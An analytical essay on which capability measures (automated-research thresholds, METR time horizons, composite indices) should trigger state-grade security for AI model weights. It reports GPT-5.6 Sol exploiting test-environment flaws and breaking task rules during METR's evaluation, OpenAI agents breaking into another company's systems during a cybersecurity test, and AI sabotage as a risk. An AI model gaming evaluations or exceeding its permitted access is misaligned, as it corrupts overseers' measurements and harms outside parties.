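In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. The lower level covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level covered models that could dramatically accelerate progress in effective compute. Two months later, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard at the time had to stop. One reason it gave was that the main danger at the lower level was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, and such sabotage generally did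 not depend on anyone stealing weights. Entry-level automation was therefore a weak reason for state-grade security in Anthropic's own view.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the lower level, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it published version 3.0, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

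Version 3.4, in July, dealt with a less obvious case. Suppose that without AI's help, growth in effective compute would have slowed to threefold a year, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. Ninefold growth is threefold growth twice over (3 × 3 = 9), so the tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without them, even though progress would be no faster than in earlier years.

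Anthropic decided that this case does not cross the threshold. The threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI produces better AI at an increasing pace. If other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI, the current trend may continue. Under the current policy, progress crosses the threshold only if it is twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen sustained for at least three model generations without them. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

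This makes more sense for a threshold about runaway progress than for one about theft. In the example, the owner had not crossed the threshold, but a state that stole the weights would still gain a model that had doubled the owner's rate of progress. A state further behind might also have more easy improvements left to find, so its progress could speed up even though the owner's had not.

Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions have clarified its meaning but also made it depend on more judgements. Anthropic now has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, how much of any acceleration came from automation and whether the acceleration will continue.

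### What the companies promise

Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations to the industry, and SL4 appears only among the recommendations. Its plans for this threshold include "moonshot" research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic says it had launched these projects by April 2026. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats. None of these plans commits the company to a particular security level by a particular date.

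Some of the other duties are firmer. If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic redacts important information from its public risk report, the company must give a fuller version to at least one outside reviewer. It will also ask the reviewer to publish an assessment. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

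Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a model past the threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make the same kind of argument. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

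Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak security. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have models past the threshold, and one rival has SL4 while the other has SL2. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors have strong protections. It has promised only to make a significant effort to match the better-protected rival, and only if it could do so at similar or lower cost. It could still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

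Google recommends SL4 for automated research but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. As with its other thresholds, Google may accept a lower level if its security matches that of similar models from other developers. Whatever level it accepts must apply to further development as well as to release. This matters because a thief can steal a model that its developer never releases.

OpenAI makes the strongest written commitment, because its Critical level requires a halt to development. But the halt lasts only until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its own standard. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

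OpenAI first had to apply a Critical level in August 2026, for cyberattacks rather than self-improvement. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for its Astra model. It promised stronger weight protection and encryption, and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. The announcement did not specify which attackers the new weight protections should stop.

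Other work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). It released the model two days later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model.

The Critical level therefore led to real changes in security, but the release came only 27 days after the first announcement. In that time a company can encrypt files and restrict access, but it can't build the specialised hardware and isolated facilities that state-grade security requires. If OpenAI handled a Critical rating for self-improvement the same way, the halt could end long before its weights were safe from a leading intelligence service.

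### Should a company wait for its rivals?

Anthropic justifies its conditions as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The cautious developer would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly believes that its recommended security levels will do little for society unless the whole field adopts them.

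The argument has some force for theft, because a thief can choose the easier target. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and a state that tries to steal both has a 60% chance of success against ordinary security and a 10% chance against SL4. If the attempts are independent, the state has an 84% chance of getting at least one model if both companies have ordinary security. If one company builds SL4, the chance falls to 64%. If both do, it falls to 19%. The first company to build SL4 reduces the risk by 20 percentage points and the second by 45, so each company's spending reduces the risk more if the other spends too.

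However, the first company's security spending still helps, especially if its model is better than its rival's, because the state can then steal only the weaker model. The spending also protects the company's own investment, which gives it a commercial reason to build SL4 security whatever its rivals do. The collective action argument therefore applies more strongly to pausing development than to improving security.

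Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If two companies each promise to build SL4 once the other has it, both keep their promises even if neither builds it. One company has to move first, or someone else has to make both move together. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably third-party oversight of all the leading developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining collective action by the companies with government intervention to keep safety in step with capabilities. But no rule now in force requires SL4, and companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

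Critics of the conditions can also point to Anthropic's history. Anthropic says its earlier policy was successful in forcing it to act, and it hopes its new public goals will do the same. But it describes those goals as ambitions, not hard commitments, so it can miss one without breaking a promise.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of what a developer gives up by acting alone. OpenAI reported that it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but still released Astra in early September.

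A short pause sets a company back much less than a long one, though. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a company that stops all progress for two weeks falls behind by a factor of about 1.09. If it stops for two years because it has only just begun to build SL4, it falls behind by a factor of 81. Few companies would keep a promise to pause that long while their rivals carried on. A promise to start building early would set a company back far less, because it could continue its research during construction. The company also would not need to know what its rivals were doing.

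## The case for task length as the trigger

To apply a threshold for automated research, a company has to judge how much AI has changed its own pace of work. Testing a model on a fixed set of tasks is simpler. METR does this to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

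### How METR measures a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks had no valid human times and were assigned an expert's value instead.

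METR then runs the model six times on each of the same tasks, using software that gives it access to tools. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and people review any run in which the model may have broken the rules. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

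Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. The left side is the log-odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and the slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is where *p* is 0.8.

Suppose a model has a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Each halving of the task length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings shorter, or about a fifth as long. The 80% horizon is therefore about 3.2 hours. On the same curve, the model would succeed at 92% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks.

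A trigger therefore has to specify the reliability as well as the length. A thief who can easily check answers might accept 50% reliability, since the model can try again after a failure. But retries don't help with tasks the model always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, one attempt per task gives 50% overall. Four attempts give about 65%, compared with 94% if every attempt were an independent coin toss.

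### What speaks for task length

Task length is easy to understand. A minister or a general knows what a skilled person can do in a week, but may have no idea what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can do.

Task length is also directly linked to autonomous work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that AI agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. A model that knows a great deal may still need a person to guide it every few minutes. If a model can work through a week-long project alone, a state that steals it gains something closer to extra staff and can run as many copies as its chips allow.

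The third advantage is that task length has followed a trend since 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of a few seconds at most. By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. A developer can extend the trend to estimate when its future models will reach a given horizon, which provides some of the advance notice that makes compute attractive as a trigger.

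The amount of notice depends on the doubling time, and METR's estimates of that have changed. The first three rows below are from METR (2026), which published its current set of 228 tasks in January. The last row is from Faisal.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
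| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The November figure also implies growth of tenfold a year, so the slowdown is not yet visible.

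Small differences in the doubling time have large effects on a forecast. On the original trend, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon were 40 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours about seven months later, around mid-2027.

Forecasters who know the data well have also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released weeks later, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, soon called the forecast much too conservative. Underestimating progress is the more dangerous error for security, because a developer that expects slow progress starts building too late. If horizons grew tenfold a year and the lead time were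 two years, the latest safe trigger would be a hundredth of the danger line.

### Task length in policy

Anthropic used task length to define its October 2024 checkpoint, which replaced its threshold for self-replicating models. The checkpoint covered models able to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and it worked like the first stage of a staged trigger.

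Models soon exceeded the range. On METR's January 2026 tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a horizon of two hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. A developer that waited to act until models reached the bottom of the range would have had about ten months before its competitors' models passed the top.

OpenAI uses task length to describe a goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement attaches no security level to the milestone.

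METR's chart of time horizons has also influenced the wider debate. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, it is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. Nguyen and Fithian say it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. But no time horizon triggers SL4 or SL5 under the thresholds for automated research at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, or under the compute rules in Europe and the United States.

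METR itself did not rely on the horizon when it had to judge a real threshold. In 2026 it assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical level for self-improvement. METR began measuring the model's horizon but considered none of the results robust. It concluded that the model was below Critical based on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

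That evaluation also raises the question of who should measure task length. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If a measurement could oblige a company to spend heavily on SL4, the evaluator would need the right to publish it.

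### The readings of 2026

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ so much because the model often exploited flaws in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR normally scores such runs as failures, but it also calculated the results with those runs left out and with them counted as successes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
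| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rule-breaking runs scored as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rule-breaking runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rule-breaking runs scored as successes | over 270 hours | – |

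The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is this wide because leaving out the rule-breaking runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks.

A 40-hour trigger would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the scoring rules but not under METR's standard one. The standard rule makes sense for measuring honest work, but it understates the ability of any model that breaks rules on tasks it could have solved properly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model breaks rules. A model could therefore fall below the trigger because it broke rules, even though its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

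### Too few long tasks

The intervals were already widening before GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. The reading for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder and adds that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

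METR had tried to prevent this. The January update raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. The interval's upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

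Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of labor. If four people each attempted 30 week-long tasks, the work would take 4,800 hours in total, or more than two working years for one person, and METR would learn little from the failed attempts. By the time they finished, testing the best models might require even longer tasks.

METR published its next set of tasks on November 20, 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include much longer ones, but Faisal reports that their human times are mostly estimates. The task-length estimate of about a week for GPT-6 Astra therefore rests largely on experts' guesses about how long people would take.

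Fast growth makes these errors less serious for a trigger than they look. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the whole interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, corresponds to about ten months of progress. A cautious developer could act when the upper limit of the interval reached the trigger, and would start less than a year too early if the lower limit were right. Building ten months early costs money, but much less than a stolen model might. The three scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol are a bigger problem, since the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours corresponds to more than 16 months of progress.

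### Software tests and real work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed widely in length. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to view a screen and operate a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on such tasks.

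A software horizon still helps predict automated AI research, much of which is programming, but it is weaker evidence of near-general capability. A regulator could require a given horizon in each of several fields, such as logistics, engineering design and intelligence analysis, but someone would have to write and time a separate set of tasks for each. Progress in software may also be unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models easily because they can check answers automatically.

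Even within software, METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Each has complete instructions and a score that a program can calculate. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

The November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too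 few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time.

Companies' own data suggest a large gap between tests and daily work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours in OpenAI's own work, compared with about a week on METR's new tasks. Results also varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

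Naam (2026) makes the strongest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the horizon in internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may arise because Naam had to infer the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index, and because employees may hand over different kinds of task from the ones METR chooses.

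If test horizons were always 30 times too long, a regulator could correct for the gap by setting the trigger 30 times higher. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. If the ratio keeps growing, no fixed factor can correct for it, and a trigger based on METR's tasks would come earlier and earlier relative to the work models can really do.

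### The human times and the fitted curve

Nguyen and Fithian tested how much the readings depend on METR's choice of curve. The standard formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced that assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, though METR's assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases. Any plausible trigger for state-grade security would be set at tasks that take days or weeks, so this flaw affects the history of the trend more than the trigger.

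The 80% horizon can also fall when a model improves, because METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. Suppose the model with a 16-hour horizon gets better at very long tasks and no worse at short ones. The fitted curve becomes flatter, with its slope falling from 0.6 to 0.5. The 50% horizon rises to 18 hours, but the 80% horizon falls from 3.2 to 2.6 hours, so a trigger based on the 80% horizon could lapse. METR's author would prefer a more flexible curve where there are enough tasks to fit one.

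Human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 16 hours could mean anything from 7 to 37 hours. METR's author similarly considers the trend reliable and any one model's horizon imprecise.

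This is awkward for a trigger, which depends on the level rather than the trend. Changing the tasks can be enough to move a model past the trigger. When METR adopted its new set in January 2026, the reading for GPT-5 rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, although the model had not changed. A rule with a three-hour trigger would have started to apply to GPT-5 that day. Regulators could avoid this by fixing the set of tasks in the rule, but models would soon saturate that set.

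In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. The step from one hour to two may be a much larger or smaller improvement than the step from 50 hours to 100. A trigger can still work, because it only requires models above the line to be more capable than models below it. The objection is a bigger problem for forecasts, because they assume that the next doubling will take about as long as the last.

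### From horizon to automated work

Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show how much work a model can take over. METR's author points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. In the example with a 16-hour horizon, the fitted curve reaches 98% success at a task length of about 11 minutes. METR does not publish horizons at such high reliability, and its author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths.

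Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work automated. Suppose a person has to step in ten times during a project, for six minutes each time. A better model needs help only five times, but its mistakes are more complicated and take 12 minutes each to fix, so the person still spends an hour on the project. To estimate a productivity gain from a horizon, METR would need detailed records of how people spend their time when they work with the model.

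The link to economic value is also uncertain. OpenAI compared models' success on freelance programming jobs with the prices of those jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, and found no correlation. METR's author does not know why. The result covers only one set of jobs, but it is evidence against the assumption that longer horizons always mean more valuable work.

Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve colleagues, managers and changing plans. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who reports to a manager every week, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so its method cannot distinguish between these two cases.

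A model with a short horizon can still be valuable. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Translating and sorting millions of intercepted messages for an intelligence service is work of this kind. A model with a one-hour horizon could do much of it, but a trigger set at a week or a month would leave that model's weights without state-grade protection.

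## The case for a composite capability index

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and they are nearly too easy to measure the best models. A composite capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one number. The tests can cover physics, office work and general knowledge as well as programming, and whoever runs the index can add harder tests as models master the old ones.

### Three designs

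The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 tests. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single underlying level of ability, *C*, and that each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*. The model's expected score on the test is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Suppose two tests have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 160. A model with an ability of 150 would score 88% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. A model with an ability of 170 would score 98% and 73%. The harder test separates the two models by 46 percentage points, compared with 10 for the easier test.

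The same formula links old tests to new ones. If a model scores 88% on one test and 27% on another with the same slope, the second test must be 30 points harder. Epoch AI can then compare a model that took only the old test with one that took only the new test. It estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from every result it has.

Predictions depend only on the gap between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would not change them. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

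The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a weighted average instead. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, published in October 2026, has four categories, each weighted 25%.

| Category | Tests and weights | What models have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Complete business projects, operate office software and answer questions about long documents |
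| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% | Change real software projects and complete technical tasks by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | Carry out research workflows and solve research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Recall facts without inventing any and answer expert questions |

Category scores in Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* show how the average works. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. The mean is 26.05, which rounds to the model's official total of 26.

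*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), uses a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a model that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

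The latest Epoch index readings in the table below come from Miller (2026), *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Sets New AI Benchmark Over OpenAI*. Those for the Intelligence Index come from two Artificial Analysis publications, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, ahead of the models shown.

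| Index | Date | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 161; GPT-5.5 Pro: 159 |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62; Gemini 4 Neon: 61; Gemini 4 Carbon: 60; Claude Opus 5.5: 59 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 2025 | GPT-5: 57%; GPT-4: 27% |

### What an index offers

An index combines several tests, so an odd result on one matters less. If nine equally weighted test scores were each off by about six points, and their errors were independent, the average would be off by about two. The benefit is smaller in practice because some errors affect many tests at once, for instance when a developer trains a model heavily on test-like tasks.

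An index can also stay useful longer than the individual tests it combines. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that a single test is useful for one to three years, after which the best models score too close to the maximum to tell them apart. If SL4 takes two years to build, a trigger based on one test could stop working before the protection is ready.

Writing a single longer-lasting test is difficult. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to models near that level. Spreading the same number of questions over many difficulty levels leaves few at each, which makes the results noisy. An index can link several narrow tests to cover a wide range without losing as much precision.

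Of the four proxies, an index also comes closest to measuring near-general capability. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. A specialised model may score low even if it excels in its own field. An index therefore suits a trigger for general value, but a model that was good only at, say, designing weapons would need a separate trigger.

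The Epoch scale makes it simple to allow for lead time. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150, and Fable 5 reached 161 ten months later, a rise of about 13 points a year. At that pace, if SL4 takes two years to build, a developer would have to start at least 26 points below the score considered dangerous. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, though, and the developer would need a margin in case progress sped up.

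Such an acceleration might be a useful warning. A point on the Epoch scale has no meaning alone, but a change in the slope of scores over time indicates that progress has sped up or slowed. If the leading score had been rising by 13 points a year and began rising by 26, the developer would have reason to look for a cause, such as automated research.

Lewis doubts that such changes in slope are reliable. The Epoch index and METR's time horizons both showed an acceleration in 2024, but Lewis argues that a shared measurement error could explain it, partly because the choice of tests depends on what current models can do. If so, agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it appears. A steeper slope would justify an investigation and some early spending on security, but would be weak grounds for requiring SL5.

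### General measures in existing rules

Google already uses general capability benchmarks to help decide when a model needs closer assessment. It assesses every new frontier model against its danger thresholds before the first external release. For later versions, it checks whether capabilities have risen materially, based on the model's size, origins, types of input and output, and benchmark results. If the rise could undermine Google's earlier reasons for considering the model safe, the company assesses the new version. Google can run the same check on models that are not at the frontier.

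The general tests therefore act as a filter, much as Heim and Koessler wanted compute to do, but don't determine the security level. Google's framework sets no score threshold for a material rise.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more closely connected to an index, because it concerns the pace of progress in "aggregate capabilities", and measuring that pace requires some way to combine different capabilities. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch index, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The two versions share too few results to compare their scores directly, so an outsider could not use Epoch AI's public figures to check Anthropic's.

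The EU's AI Act goes further and gives general capability a legal role. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
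- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The Annex does not specify the relative importance of these criteria or a passing score for the benchmarks. Some of the criteria are also poor guides to how much security a model's weights need. For example, a developer may keep its most valuable model for its own research. That model would have no registered users, but a foreign intelligence service would still want it.

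The Act allows a more exact rule. It empowers the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes, so the Commission could adopt an index without a new law. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relatively, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. An index could put a number on that comparison. For example, the rule could cover every model within five points of the leader. But the definition would apply to the leading models even if none of them were worth an OC5 operation to steal.

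### Who chooses the weights

Any average depends on its weights, and reasonable people can disagree about them. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42% and 63%. The index gives the two tests equal weight, so the models tie when only these two are averaged.

| Weights | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
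|---|---|---|
| Equal | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Coding two thirds, science one third | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Coding one third, science two thirds | 54.7 | 56.0 |

A trigger set at 50 on these two tests would cover only Opus 5.5 in the second row, and a trigger set at 55 would cover only GPT-6 Astra in the third. A finance ministry, a defence ministry and the companies that would have to pay for the security might well prefer different weightings of the tests.

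Defenders of an index can reply that such reversals affect only models that are nearly equal. A trigger has to separate models that need state-grade security from those that don't, so the order of the top two is irrelevant if both are well above the threshold. Changing how much each test counts would not move a model that scores 20 on every test past one that scores 60 on every test.

Epoch AI uses a statistical model to weight the tests in its index instead of setting the weights by hand. The model infers each test's difficulty from the results and gives more influence to the tests that provide the most information about ability. This removes one source of dispute, but someone still has to choose the tests, and those that best distinguish AI models may not best predict economic or military value.

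That choice can have large effects. Under version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. Under version 5, the gap was 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as open-weight, although its weights had not yet been published, and 26 points among models whose weights anyone could already download. The size of the gap matters because a state gains little by stealing a model that is only slightly better than a free one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, however, found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. A regulator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much a Chinese thief would gain, depending on which tests it used.

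### A scale with no natural line

A score of 160 on the Epoch index or 60 on the Intelligence Index doesn't mark any particular threshold, unlike the pass mark on a licensing exam. A regulator that wanted to base a trigger on either index would have to connect the score to something the regulator understood.

An index trigger could be based on task length. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 and has a horizon of 3.6 hours, so a 40-hour horizon, about three and a half doublings longer, would correspond to a score of about 167. The relationship seems to have held reasonably well. Fable 5's score of 161 implies a horizon of about 16.5 hours, and METR measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. However, any error in METR's measurements would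 carry over to a trigger set this way.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* compares AI models with people. It adds human results to an Epoch-style statistical model and splits ability into four parts. It estimates that the leading AI models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and were reaching the level of a "skilled generalist" on agentic tasks around the summer of 2026. Human experts still led on fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems). If the trend stayed linear, AI models would pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028. Those dates are uncertain because four of the statistical model's ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

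*A Definition of AGI* uses a human reference point, but a trigger set at a score of 100% would probably come too late. A model that can't hear and works slowly would score below 100%, yet it could still write software, analyse intelligence and plan supply lines better than most staff officers. A regulator would have to pick a lower number, such as 80%, and would then face the original problem of justifying it.

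The lack of a natural threshold does not rule out an index, because 10²⁶ operations and a 40-hour task are not natural thresholds either. Governments often set limits on continuous scales, such as speed. But they can use accident records to set a speed limit, and nobody has comparable records of what states have gained by stealing models with different index scores.

### New versions, and scores that move

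An index can remain in use longer than its tests only if someone keeps replacing them. Between June and October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped or revised every test in its index. The test with the largest weight in the list it published in June, 20%, was built on work tasks from 44 occupations, and by late October it was no longer in the index.

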